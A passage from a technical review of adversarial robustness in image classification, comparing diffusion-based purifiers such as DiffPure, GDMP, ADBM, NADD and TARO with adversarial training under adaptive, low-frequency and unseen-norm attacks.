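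A likely reason is that the diffusion model, like the denoising networks Zhou and colleagues studied, can turn a small change into one larger than the classifier has learned to withstand. A better attack on the combination could only make the loss larger. However, neither classifier had trained on purified images, and one that did might lose less. Such training would be very slow because every training attack would have to go through the diffusion model.

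### Guidance brings the attack back

Adding noise discards some of the image's content, so several purifiers use the original input to guide the reverse process. GDMP, the system in *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification*, pulls the image towards the input at each denoising step to preserve that content. If the input contains an attack, the guidance also reintroduces it.

Lee and Kim tested GDMP without guidance and with guidance based on two measures of similarity: the average squared difference between pixels, and SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

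| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Squared difference | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Guidance improved clean accuracy by up to six points but removed most of the robustness. The three versions look almost the same under BPDA, and anyone relying on that attack would have chosen the least robust one.

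### Attacks that steer the diffusion model

Defenders of purification often reason that a diffusion model produces only natural-looking images, so an attack cannot survive it. There is mathematics behind this. With a perfect diffusion model, the probability that an input x becomes the purified image $\hat{x}$ is

$$\Pr(\hat{x}\mid x)\ \propto\ p(\hat{x})\,\exp\left(-\frac{\alpha(t)\,\|\hat{x}-x\|_2^2}{2\,(1-\alpha(t))}\right)$$

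where p is the distribution of natural images. The output is likely to be an image that is common in nature and close to the input. An adversarial image is very rare in nature, so it should almost never come out.

In *DiffBreak*, Kassis and colleagues object that the real diffusion model is a neural network with flaws of its own. They describe the network's behaviour at each denoising step by a set of parameters that depend on the input. They prove that a gradient attack, by following the average gradient through the purifier, amounts to choosing those parameters so that the output is misclassified. The network's stored weights never change, but the attacker partly controls what the network does by choosing its input.

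The proof mainly uses the chain rule and the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. It shows what the attack aims for but does not show how often the attack succeeds, which only experiments can settle. Even so, it makes specially designed attacks less necessary. DiffAttack, from 2023, adds a separate loss at every denoising step to push the process off course. DiffHammer is based on the assumption that only some random runs are vulnerable, and it concentrates on those. If Kassis and colleagues are right, an ordinary attack with correct gradients should do about as well as either.

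Getting correct gradients turned out to be hard. Besides the small number of EOT runs, Kassis and colleagues found four problems in earlier code:

- Rounding changed the time values slightly, so the gradient calculation ran the network at different noise levels from the purification itself.
- Some code did not reuse the same random noise when computing the gradient. This matters little for DiffPure but can spoil the gradient for guided purifiers.
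- The calculation left out the influence of the input through the guidance. That guidance is often itself a gradient, and standard software does not differentiate a gradient again unless told to.
- DiffHammer's version of Lee and Kim's surrogate departed from the original and distorted the gradient.

Fixing these problems had a modest effect when each attacked image went through the purifier only once. With ten attack steps, DiffPure had 48.1% accuracy, compared with 62.1% under an earlier attack, and GDMP had 19.5%, compared with 24.5% under Lee and Kim's. *ADBM* reported a lower figure for DiffPure, 45.8%, using a much longer attack. Changing how the test counts a success caused the biggest drop.

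### Repeated tries and majority votes

Kassis and colleagues ran three attacks with corrected gradients on 256 CIFAR-10 images, using the larger classifier.

| Attack | DiffPure, any error counts | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, any error counts | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 17.2% | 39.5% | 7.0% | 16.8% |
| DiffAttack | 15.6% | 39.5% | 3.9% | 14.5% |
| DiffHammer | 10.2% | 38.3% | 7.8% | 25.4% |

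In the "any error" columns, the test purifies the image ten times at each of up to 100 attack steps, and the attack succeeds as soon as one run gives a wrong label. An attacker who submits one final image ten times gets far fewer chances, because the real system draws fresh noise each time. The 17.2% is therefore probably too pessimistic for a system that limits the number of attempts.

The majority vote more than doubled DiffPure's accuracy under all three attacks, but 39.5% is still far below what adversarial training achieves at the same budget. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, DiffPure with a majority vote had 29.7% and 32.8% accuracy with two classifiers. Nie and colleagues had reported 44.4% and 43.2% for the same designs.

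DiffAttack and DiffHammer mostly did little better than plain AutoAttack, as the theorem suggests, and DiffHammer did clearly worse on GDMP with voting. Kassis and colleagues attribute the differences in the "any error" columns to chance. That is hard to accept for DiffPure, because DiffHammer succeeded on 18 more of the 256 images than AutoAttack did.

Omitting the guidance from the gradient mattered most for MimicDiffusion. This purifier starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that ignores the guidance has no useful gradient. Its reported accuracy was 92.7% with the smaller classifier, but Kassis and colleagues measured 25.8% by majority vote over 128 runs, and 2.7% when any error counted as a failure.

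### Low-frequency changes

The noise in DiffPure hides fine, pixel-by-pixel changes better than smooth ones that spread over many neighbouring pixels. Kassis and colleagues built an attack around this weakness, adapting a method for removing watermarks from pictures. It works in three stages:

1. Add a change to the image, as an ordinary attack would.
2. Pass the result through a chain of smoothing filters. Every pixel has its own filter weights, so the attack can smooth heavily where people will not notice and leave sensitive areas alone.
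3. Adjust the added change and all the filter weights together, to make the classifier fail after purification while keeping the picture looking the same.

This attack had to keep the LPIPS distance below 0.05, a threshold from earlier work, rather than stay within an $l_\infty$ or $l_2$ budget. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look by comparing the features that a trained network extracts from them.

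The attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a majority vote over 128 runs, to 2.7% with the smaller classifier and 3.1% with the larger. For GDMP, the figures were 0.0% and 0.4%. On ImageNet, no combination of purifier and classifier kept more than 0.4% accuracy. An adversarially trained classifier did not help, with 0.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

These results cannot replace the $l_\infty$ figures, because the attacker worked under different constraints. DiffPure's best-tested accuracy at 8/255 with a majority vote is still about 39%. Some of the successful images may also look more different to people than their LPIPS scores indicate, since LPIPS relies on a neural network and the attack optimises against it. Kassis and colleagues published sample images but did not run a new study with viewers. Still, an attacker would naturally try smooth changes, and an accuracy near zero leaves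 little doubt that they work.

### Where the robustness comes from

DiffPure keeps some robustness under $l_\infty$ attack even if it does not reliably return attacked images to the distribution of natural images. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, which introduced the training method ADDT, attributes much of this robustness to randomness.

Once the random numbers for a run are fixed, the purifier and classifier form a deterministic network, which has adversarial examples like any other. Different random numbers give a different network with different adversarial examples. The attacker doesn't know which network will be used, so they have to find one change to the input that works on most of them. Knowing the random numbers in advance would make this far easier, which is consistent with the low accuracies in *PurSAMERE* under an attack that faced no randomness.

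Nie and colleagues also found that DiffPure's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9% when they replaced the random reverse process with a deterministic one. Part of that gap arose because their attack was weak and was less effective against the random version. Under the stronger attack in *ADBM*, accuracy was 45.8% with the random reverse process and 41.2% with a deterministic one. Both versions began by adding random noise, so the comparison measures only the effect of randomness in the reverse steps.

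This protection depends on the attacker getting few tries, and it gives no reason to expect that a purifier will repair an attacked picture.

### Training the diffusion model on attacks

DiffPure's diffusion model learns to remove added noise from clean images, but during an attack its input is an attacked image with added noise. ADBM fine-tunes the model to recover the clean image from that input.

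Let $\bar{\alpha}_t$ play the part of α after t noise steps, let T be the number of steps the purifier uses, and let $\epsilon_a$ be the attack on a clean image $x_0$. The training images are

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,(x_0+s_t\,\epsilon_a)+\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $s_t$ is the share of the attack still present. The whole attack is there at the start of the reverse process, so $s_T=1$, and none should be left at the end, so $s_0=0$. The shares in between follow from how a diffusion model works. Each reverse step mixes the current noisy image with an estimate of the clean one, using weights that depend only on the noise levels. The mixing shrinks the attack by a known factor, and the training images have to follow the same schedule. Otherwise the correct step would depend on $\epsilon_a$, which the defender never sees. This requirement gives

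$$s_t=\frac{(1-\bar{\alpha}_t)/\bar{\alpha}_t}{(1-\bar{\alpha}_T)/\bar{\alpha}_T}$$

The attack shrinks in proportion to the ratio of noise to picture. With T = 100, about a quarter of it remains after half the steps.

The network $\epsilon_\theta$ predicts noise, and the purifier uses the prediction to estimate the clean image as

$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

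Setting this equal to $x_0$ and solving for the prediction gives the training target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)=\epsilon+s_t\,\sqrt{\frac{\bar{\alpha}_t}{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}\;\epsilon_a$$

ADBM minimises the squared difference between the two sides. An ordinary diffusion model uses the same loss, but with ε alone as the target. Because the change is small, developers can fine-tune an existing model. Fine-tuning took about a tenth of the original training steps.

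The training attacks come from three steps of PGD against the frozen classifier. The noise and the time t stay fixed during each update, which avoids averaging over random runs. Letting either vary removed most of the benefit.

*ADBM* also proves that if the training loss reaches zero, a single large denoising step removes the attack completely. This guarantee covers only attacks for which the loss is small, and a later attacker can search for attacks for which it is not.

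On CIFAR-10 with the larger classifier, ADBM averaged 53.5% accuracy under $l_\infty$, $l_1$ and $l_2$ attacks, compared with 49.1% for DiffPure, which is the 4.4-point gain that *ADBM* reports in its summary. Under the $l_\infty$ attack used in training, ADBM had 47.7% accuracy and DiffPure had 42.2%, each with an uncertainty of about two points. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison, which was also trained on $l_\infty$ attacks, had 70.7% under AutoAttack, 23 points more than ADBM.

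Under black-box attacks, by contrast, the diffusion denoisers did better than adversarial training. On photographed house numbers, the Square attack left ADBM with 93.3% accuracy, DiffPure with 92.2% and the best adversarially trained network with 67.2%. Random purification makes the classifier's scores vary between queries, so it is hard to measure whether a change to the image helped a query-based attack. The advantage disappears when the attacker knows the system. Lee and Kim measured only 34.3% accuracy for DiffPure under such an attack on the same dataset, with slightly less noise.

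AGDM leaves the diffusion model unchanged and guides the reverse process with a second network, adversarially trained to make the guidance harder to corrupt than GDMP's. For the smaller classifier, *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) lists AGDM at 64.1% and DiffPure at 51.3% under PGD with EOT. Lee and Kim's attack had cut DiffPure to 46.8% with that classifier, so the attack behind these two figures was probably weaker, and AGDM's 64.1% may also be too high.

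### Replies in 2026

NADD adds far more noise than DiffPure. At its preferred setting, the noise is strong enough to mask the attack even along the attack's own direction, but it also destroys most of the image. NADD therefore steers the reverse process towards a random point in a thin ring around the input. This point is meant to be close enough to the input to keep its content, but far enough away not to reproduce the attack.

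The ring achieves only part of this. *NADD* reports its best results with an outer radius between 0.4 and 1.0, while a full-budget $l_\infty$ attack moves a CIFAR-10 image by at least 1.74. The clean image can therefore lie well outside the ring, in which case the steering brings most of the attack back. Consistent with this, robust accuracy was close to zero when the steering continued to the very end. NADD works only because it stops steering while some noise is left and lets the diffusion model finish alone.

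Under PGD with EOT, NADD had 59.5% accuracy with the smaller CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 55.8% for Lee and Kim's purifier and 66.0% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. The NADD paper claims a record of 44.2% on ImageNet under AutoAttack. That comparison looks uneven, because its figures for DiffPure and Lee and Kim's purifier are identical to those Lee and Kim obtained with PGD, which is usually the stronger attack on random purifiers. NADD is a clearer advance in speed, since it cleans an ImageNet picture in about one second and Lee and Kim's purifier takes 47. The main tests of NADD cover $l_\infty$ and $l_2$ attacks but not low-frequency changes.

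TARO does not run a reverse process at all. It improves the image by repeated small updates, and for each one it does the following:

1. Add a little noise to one copy of the current image and more noise to another.
2. Denoise both. The first result, $u_f$, keeps fine detail but may keep some of the attack. The second, $u_c$, is smoother and has lost more of both.
3. Move the image towards $u_c+\gamma\,(u_f-u_c)$, where γ controls how much detail to restore.

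A variant, TARO-AA, adds a network trained to recognise adversarial changes. Wesego and Rooshenas report the following results on CIFAR-10 with the smaller classifier.

| Attack | TARO | TARO-AA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 92.6% |
| 20-step PGD with EOT, approximate gradient | 88.3% | 86.9% |
| AutoAttack with EOT, through all the updates | 71.1% | 87.5% |
| Low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak* | – | 90.1% |

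Plain TARO lost 17 points when the attack followed the gradient through all the updates, so its 88.3% is unreliable, but TARO-AA lost none. TARO-AA also scored 90.1% under the low-frequency attack, where DiffPure with a newer diffusion model scored 0.0%. If these results are right, TARO-AA is more robust than any adversarially trained classifier on RobustBench.

That claim needs more evidence. The low-frequency test used 64 images and 20 EOT runs, and the AutoAttack test used 128 images. AutoAttack has repeatedly been less effective than PGD against random purifiers, and the table has no PGD result with the full gradient. TARO-AA's updates also treat the outputs of its networks as constants. If an attack does the same, its gradient omits how those networks respond to the image. Wesego and Rooshenas tested for this by removing the step, and accuracy fell by only about one point, but they used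 the 20-step PGD attack.

The figures for NADD and TARO come from their designers. The original figures for DiffPure, GDMP and MimicDiffusion also came from their designers, and all three methods lost a large part of their reported accuracy when other researchers rebuilt the attack.

### Vision-language models

A purifier could be especially useful in front of a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text together. Such models are so large that adversarial training takes a great deal of computation. *ADBM* suggests cleaning the pictures first and leaving the model unchanged, but does not test this. The nearest test is of CLIPure, which protects classification with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions. CLIPure adjusts each input by repeated updates and has two versions, one of which uses a diffusion model. Their reported accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack were 91.1%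 and 88.0%. Wesego and Rooshenas found that the attack had not followed the gradient through the updates, because the software discards that information by default. When they changed the setting, both accuracies fell to 0.0%.

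## Attacks of a kind not used in training

On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained classifiers resist $l_\infty$ attacks better than any thoroughly tested purifier, so the case for a denoiser depends on attacks not used in adversarial training. DiffPure is trained without any attacks, so its training gives no reason to expect it to work against one kind and fail against another. An adversarially trained classifier learns to resist one set of changes, and its protection against other changes is inconsistent.

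### How far adversarial training carries over

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) trained the same CIFAR-10 network on one kind of attack at a time and tested it on the others. The $l_2$ budget was 1, twice the usual limit. The perceptual attack may change an image in any way that keeps it similar to the original as measured by LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate visual difference. Union accuracy covers the other four attacks.

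| Trained on | Clean | $l_\infty$ | $l_2$ | Warps | Recolouring | Perceptual | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l_\infty$ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| $l_2$ | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Warps | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Recolouring | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The network trained on $l_\infty$ attacks did better under recolouring than under the attack it was trained on, probably because a recolouring attacker must change all pixels of one colour in the same way and so has fewer choices. The network was almost defenceless against warps. The size of the unseen attack matters as well as the kind. Croce and Hein's $l_\infty$-trained network kept 59.8% accuracy at an $l_2$ budget of 0.5, compared with 19.2% here at a budget of 1.

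Training on $l_2$ attacks carried over better than training on $l_\infty$ attacks, and the difference was larger on ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. There the $l_2$-trained network had 46.1% accuracy under $l_\infty$ attack, while the $l_\infty$-trained one had 3.7% under $l_2$ attack.

Better $l_\infty$ training barely improves accuracy under attacks that use other norms. *ADBM* tested large CIFAR-10 networks, including one from 2020 that had 65.9% accuracy under $l_\infty$ attack, 8.3% under $l_1$ and 27.6% under $l_2$. One from 2023, trained with about 50 million generated images, had 70.7%, 8.5% and 29.0% respectively. On photographed house numbers, the network with the best $l_\infty$ accuracy, 64.0%, had 0.14% under $l_1$ attack.

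### Data on which no classifier resists both attacks

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) constructed data on which robustness to $l_\infty$ attacks rules out robustness to $l_1$ attacks. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that equals the label most of the time (say 95%), and many weak features, each normally distributed around a tiny multiple of the label.

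Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, with means of ±0.02 and standard deviations of 1. A classifier could use either source of information:

- **The strong feature alone** gives 95% accuracy. An $l_\infty$ attacker who can shift every feature by 0.04 hardly affects it. An $l_1$ attacker with a budget of 2 can turn it from +1 to −1 and reverse every answer.
- **The sum of the weak features** has a mean of ±200 and a standard deviation of 100, which gives about 98% accuracy. The $l_1$ attacker can move this sum by only 2. The $l_\infty$ attacker can move it by 400, and the classifier is then wrong about 98% of the time.

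Mixing the two does not help. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for every classifier on these data, the average of the two error rates is at least one half, which is what a classifier that always answers +1 would get. They prove a similar result for $l_\infty$ changes and small rotations. The theorem also covers a classifier with a deterministic denoiser in front of it.

Results from networks trained on several attacks show that photographs are a less extreme case than these data. But the example explains why we should expect a defence that covers more kinds of attack to perform worse in some other way.

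### DiffPure and ADBM under $l_1$ and $l_2$ attacks

DiffPure's original robust accuracy for an $l_2$ budget of 1 was 70.9% under AutoAttack. *ADBM* measured 60.8% with its stronger PGD attack. The classifiers were different, so the two figures are not exactly comparable, but the $l_2$ result fell by about 10 points, while the $l_\infty$ result, which was 70.0% in the original tests, fell by about 28.

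The table gives *ADBM*'s main comparison on CIFAR-10, with attack budgets of 8/255, 12 and 1. *ADBM* tested all the purifiers with the same adaptive PGD attack and the adversarially trained network with AutoAttack.

| Defence | Clean | $l_\infty$ | $l_1$ | $l_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on $l_\infty$ | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
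| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| DiffPure with guidance | 93.2% | 22.1% | 28.7% | 35.7% |
| ScoreOpt, another diffusion purifier | 91.4% | 13.3% | 10.9% | 28.9% |

Results on these attacks are the strongest evidence that a denoiser can make a classifier robust to more kinds of attack. DiffPure beat adversarial training by 36 points under $l_1$ attack and 32 under $l_2$, gaps far too large for chance or a slightly better attack to explain. Not all purifiers have this advantage. ScoreOpt did no better than adversarial training under $l_2$ attack and only slightly better under $l_1$.

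DiffPure's results may depend less on knowledge of natural images than on the noise it adds, which is equally strong in every direction. If so, the attack's $l_2$ length should matter most. That length can reach 1.74 for an $l_\infty$ attack but only 1 for the $l_2$ attack, which is consistent with the higher accuracy under the $l_2$ attack.

The choice of attack also mattered less for the unseen norms. With exact gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was 20 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD for $l_\infty$, about 10 points higher for $l_1$ and 3 points higher for $l_2$. An evaluation that relied on AutoAttack would therefore overstate DiffPure's robustness most under $l_\infty$.

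ADBM fine-tunes DiffPure's diffusion model on $l_\infty$ attacks, so its fine-tuning did not include $l_1$ or $l_2$ attacks. It scored 5.3 points higher than DiffPure under $l_1$ attacks and 2.5 points higher under $l_2$. Each figure has an uncertainty of about two points, so the $l_2$ gain alone could be luck. But there were similar gains on images of house numbers (5.1 and 2.4 points) and on ImageNet-100 (3.1 and 2.9), so fine-tuning on one norm probably helps a little with the others.

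*ADBM* averages accuracy over the three attacks and does not report union accuracy, which can be at most 47.7% for ADBM, 42.2% for DiffPure and 8.5% for the adversarially trained network.

*ADBM* also reports tests on ImageNet-100 with attacks that are not limited to a norm ball. Under PI-FGSM, which makes patch-like changes, ADBM had 42.7% accuracy, DiffPure 38.4% and the better of two adversarially trained networks 29.4%. Under two attacks that use diffusion models, ADBM was 14 and 23 points more accurate than that network. However, the attackers did not know about the purifier, and such tests have overstated the robustness of denoisers since MagNet.

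### AToP and spatial warps

Lin and colleagues tested AToP, their adversarially fine-tuned purifier, against the warping attack of Xiao and colleagues. They compared its results with DiffPure's published figures and with those of Laidlaw and colleagues' networks, with the same $l_2$ budget of 1.

| Defence | $l_\infty$ | $l_2$ | Warps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on $l_\infty$ | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
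| Adversarial training on warps | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| DiffPure, original figures | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| AToP | 71.2% | 73.4% | 56.4% |

Both purifiers' scores against warps are as good as those of a network trained only on warps, but they may be too high, since better attacks have already lowered DiffPure's scores in the first two columns. *ADBM*'s re-test did not include warps, so 55.0% remains an upper limit that nobody has tested very hard. *DiffBreak*'s low-frequency attack, which defeated DiffPure almost completely, makes smooth changes, much like a warp, so a well-computed warping attack would probably do considerably better than the original one.

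Lin and colleagues also measured accuracy at this $l_2$ budget before and after fine-tuning, for all three kinds of damage.

| Damage before repair | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 15.0% | 22.5% |
| Noise and masking | 63.1% | 68.8% |
| Repeated masking | 26.2% | 41.6% |

Fine-tuning helped in every case, but the kind of damage had a much larger effect. The attack used the identity in place of the purifier's gradient, so all six figures may be too high.

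### A purifier designed for any threat model

Blau, Ganz and colleagues (2022), in *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models*, built a purifier much like DiffPure. It adds 140 steps' worth of noise and removes it in 14 larger steps. They used an ordinary classifier trained on clean images, so the results don't show the effect of adding a denoiser to a robust classifier.

The attack was adaptive, using PGD through the whole system and averaging over random runs. The table compares the purifier with an adversarially trained network that has the same design as the purifier's classifier.

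| Defence | $l_\infty$, 8/255 | $l_\infty$, 16/255 | $l_2$, 1 | $l_2$, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purifier | 51.1% | 37.8% | 50.8% | 19.2% |
| Adversarial training on $l_\infty$, 8/255 | 66.4% | 34.8% | 41.9% | 9.6% |

Blau and colleagues report an average accuracy on unseen attacks of 39.7% for the purifier and 28.8% for adversarial training. But the purifier's average covers all four attacks, while the adversarially trained network's average leaves out the attack used in its training, on which it does best. On the three attacks that neither was trained on, the purifier averages 35.9% and the adversarially trained network 28.8%. Over all four, the averages are 39.7% and 38.2%.

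The paper's appendix gives much higher figures for the purifier on the first 1,000 test images, including 43.6% instead of 19.2% at an $l_2$ budget of 2. Chance could explain only two or three points of that difference, so something else about the test must have differed. The lower figures are safer to rely on. The 51.1% at 8/255 is also close to the 49.0% that *ADBM* measured for DiffPure with a similar amount of noise.

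### Training on several attacks at once

A defender who can list the likely attacks can train on all of them. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, write the problem as

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta,\,y_i),\qquad \Delta=B_1\cup B_2\cup B_\infty$$

where each B is the ball for one norm. The simplest method runs PGD once for each ball and trains on the worst result, which multiplies the cost of computing attacks by the number of balls. *RAMP* notes that methods which don't always train on the strongest attack are no better on union accuracy than those that do.

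Tramèr and Boneh measured how much accuracy a network loses on CIFAR-10 when it is trained to resist both $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ attacks, with budgets of 4/255 and about 7.8 respectively. Networks trained on a single attack had 71.0% accuracy under $l_\infty$ and 66.2% under $l_1$, each against its own attack. If resisting both attacks involved no loss, one network could have a union accuracy of 66.2%, counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both attacks. Training on the worse of the two attacks on each image gave 61.1%, and training on $l_\infty$ alone gave 16.4%. The loss was therefore about five points, whereas the two kinds of robustness conflicted completely in the constructed data.

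Croce and Hein's fine-tuning, which gave a modest network 42.2% union accuracy over three norms, takes even less compute. DiffPure cannot exceed 42.2% either at the same $l_\infty$ budget, and it needs a diffusion model with 104 million parameters in front of a classifier with 267 million. A denoiser therefore offers little advantage over adversarial training against attacks that a defender can name in advance.

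Attackers can also combine methods. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker use part of the budget on an $l_\infty$ change and the rest on a rotation or shift. A network trained on both attacks had 65.7% union accuracy when the attacker had to choose one of them, and 56.0% when the attacker could mix them. Mixing $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. All the denoiser results above are for one kind of attack at a time.

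### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to cover attacks that nobody has listed by replacing the norm ball with a limit on visible difference. Their measure is LPIPS, the distance between the two images' normalised network activations φ:

$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$$

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with the condition $d(x,x')\le\epsilon$ in place of an $l_p$ budget. Projecting an image back into the set that meets this condition is difficult because a neural network defines the set. The main attack therefore maximises the classifier's error minus a penalty, which is zero within the limit and grows with the LPIPS distance beyond it.

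Either a separate network, such as AlexNet, or the classifier itself can supply φ. The table compares both versions with training on the worst of the four attacks from the earlier comparison.

| Training | Clean | $l_\infty$ | $l_2$ | Warps | Recolouring | Perceptual | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 1.1% | 21.4% |
| PAT, own activations | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 2.1% | 21.9% |
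| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 9.8% | 27.8% |

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) matched or beat multi-attack training without using any of the four attacks, and took a quarter of the time. On ImageNet-100 its union accuracy over five attacks was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for $l_2$ training and 0.5% for $l_\infty$ training. However, it loses about 20 points of $l_\infty$ accuracy on CIFAR-10, and with AlexNet it also loses 15 points of clean accuracy. It also doesn't solve the problem it was designed for, since its best accuracy under the perceptual attack is 9.8%.

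Under $l_2$ attack at the same budget, PAT scores 33% to 35%, well below the 60.8% that DiffPure scored when re-tested. Part of that gap may come from DiffPure's much larger classifier.

### Changing the first layers

Singh and colleagues made ImageNet networks more robust to attacks in norms not used in training, without a denoiser or any new training attacks. A standard ConvNeXt network starts with a patch stem, which cuts the picture into separate 4 by 4 pixel squares and converts each to features in one step. Singh and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional stem, two layers of small overlapping filters that shrink the picture gradually. The gain depended heavily on the rest of the training.

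| Training on $l_\infty$ attacks | $l_\infty$, patch → conv. | $l_2$, patch → conv. | $l_1$, patch → conv. |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 37.1 → 37.6% | 28.9 → 40.2% | 8.8 → 18.6% |
| Starting from a clean-trained network | 41.6 → 42.2% | 42.4 → 42.4% | 18.9 → 19.7% |
| The same, with heavy data augmentation | 46.5 → 47.5% | 38.1 → 47.8% | 14.9 → 24.6% |
| The same, trained six times as long | 48.6 → 49.5% | 38.0 → 48.4% | 14.9 → 24.5% |

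Starting from a clean-trained network raised the patch version's $l_2$ accuracy by 13.5 points, and the convolutional stem then gave no advantage. Heavy augmentation restored the advantage by improving the convolutional version and harming the patch version. In the larger ConvNeXt-B, the convolutional stem added only 1.6 points under $l_2$ attack and 1.0 under $l_1$. In ViT-B, a large vision transformer, it added 2.2 points under $l_2$ but lowered accuracy by 1.9 points under $l_1$.

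Filter size has no consistent effect either. In ConvNeXt, shrinking the first filters from 7 pixels to 3 raised $l_1$ accuracy from 18.7% to 27.7%. In a small vision transformer, stems that began with 7-pixel filters had the higher $l_1$ accuracy, about 33% compared with 27%, but were three to four points less accurate under $l_\infty$. Singh and colleagues leave open what causes the stem's effect.

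These results suggest that a trainable first layer, such as BFNet's bilateral filter, could help with unseen attacks even if it adds nothing on the attack used in training. They match the two-pixel example, in which several sets of weights had the same $l_\infty$ loss but different $l_1$ and $l_2$ robustness. But ordinary convolutions, which have no denoising purpose, can also give a gain of ten points, so crediting a gain of that size to a filter requires a control with ordinary layers in its place.

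A trainable first layer can also produce false robustness. Tramèr and Boneh looked inside a digit classifier trained on $l_\infty$ attacks with a budget of 0.3, and found that its first layer had learned thresholds:

$$z=\max\big(0,\ \alpha(x-0.3)\big)$$

Most pixels in a digit image are black, with a value of 0, and an $l_\infty$ attacker cannot raise them past the threshold. An $l_2$ attacker can raise a few pixels well past it, but the gradient at 0 is zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow toward this change. Accuracy was therefore high under gradient-based $l_1$ and $l_2$ attacks, but gradient-free attacks reduced it to 11.3% under $l_2$. Training on all three norms did not fix this, and the resulting network had about 50% accuracy under gradient-free attacks.

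Singh and colleagues used the full AutoAttack, which includes the gradient-free Square attack, so masking is a less likely explanation for their gains.

Singh and colleagues' results also weaken one of the comparisons in favour of purifiers. On ImageNet-100, *ADBM* compares its purifier, which had 61.3% accuracy under $l_2$ attack and 58.6% under $l_1$, with adversarially trained ResNet-50s, whose best results were 25.0% and 3.9%. Singh and colleagues trained a ViT-B with a convolutional stem on $l_\infty$ attacks alone, and it reached 56.3% and 32.1% at the same budgets on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. A better architecture therefore closes most of the $l_2$ gap but leaves a large $l_1$ gap.

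### Scoring attacks that have no budget

An unrestricted attack may use any image that people put in one class and the classifier puts in another. With a small $l_p$ budget, the tester can assume that the correct label has not changed. Without a budget, an attacker could turn a picture of a cat into a real picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. The tester therefore needs either people to check the labels, which is slow and expensive, or a proxy for human judgement.

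Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS as a proxy for human perception. They showed people an image for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then another image, and asked whether the two images were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths. The average LPIPS distance for each attack correlated strongly with the share of people who noticed a difference (r = 0.94).

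That correlation concerns averages over whole attacks, so LPIPS could still be wrong about particular images. It also concerns whether people could see a change, not what the picture showed. A sticker on a stop sign is easy to see but leaves the sign a stop sign, so any limit based on visibility would exclude the sticker.

Kang and colleagues measure robustness to unforeseen attacks with a score called Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR), which divides a classifier's accuracy under an attack, at several strengths, by the accuracy of networks trained on that attack. A score of 100 means that the classifier does as well as those networks. At the single strength that Lin and colleagues tested, the $l_\infty$-trained network would score about 9 on warps and DiffPure about 102. DiffPure's score also illustrates a weakness of UAR, because a poor attack on the purifier raises the score.

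Brown and colleagues proposed the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples challenge in 2018. Attackers may submit any image that human judges agree is clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle, and the defence fails if it confidently gives the wrong answer. *ADBM*, Lin and colleagues, and Blau and colleagues report neither a UAR score nor a result on this challenge.

### The 2026 purifiers and the missing comparison

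Most tests of recent purifiers, including AMRM-Pure and NADD, use attacks within the norm balls. TARO-AA's small test against *DiffBreak*'s low-frequency attack is an exception.

The unseen-attack results above don't include a comparison of an adversarially trained classifier with and without a denoiser. The nearest evidence is Lee and Kim's $l_\infty$ test, in which adding DiffPure lowered a strong robust classifier's accuracy by 11 points. If the combination kept most of DiffPure's accuracy under $l_1$ attack, it would lose those 11 points under the attack used in training and gain perhaps 35 under the $l_1$ attack, which was not used in training. Many defenders would benefit from that trade, but the estimate is a guess based on separate experiments.

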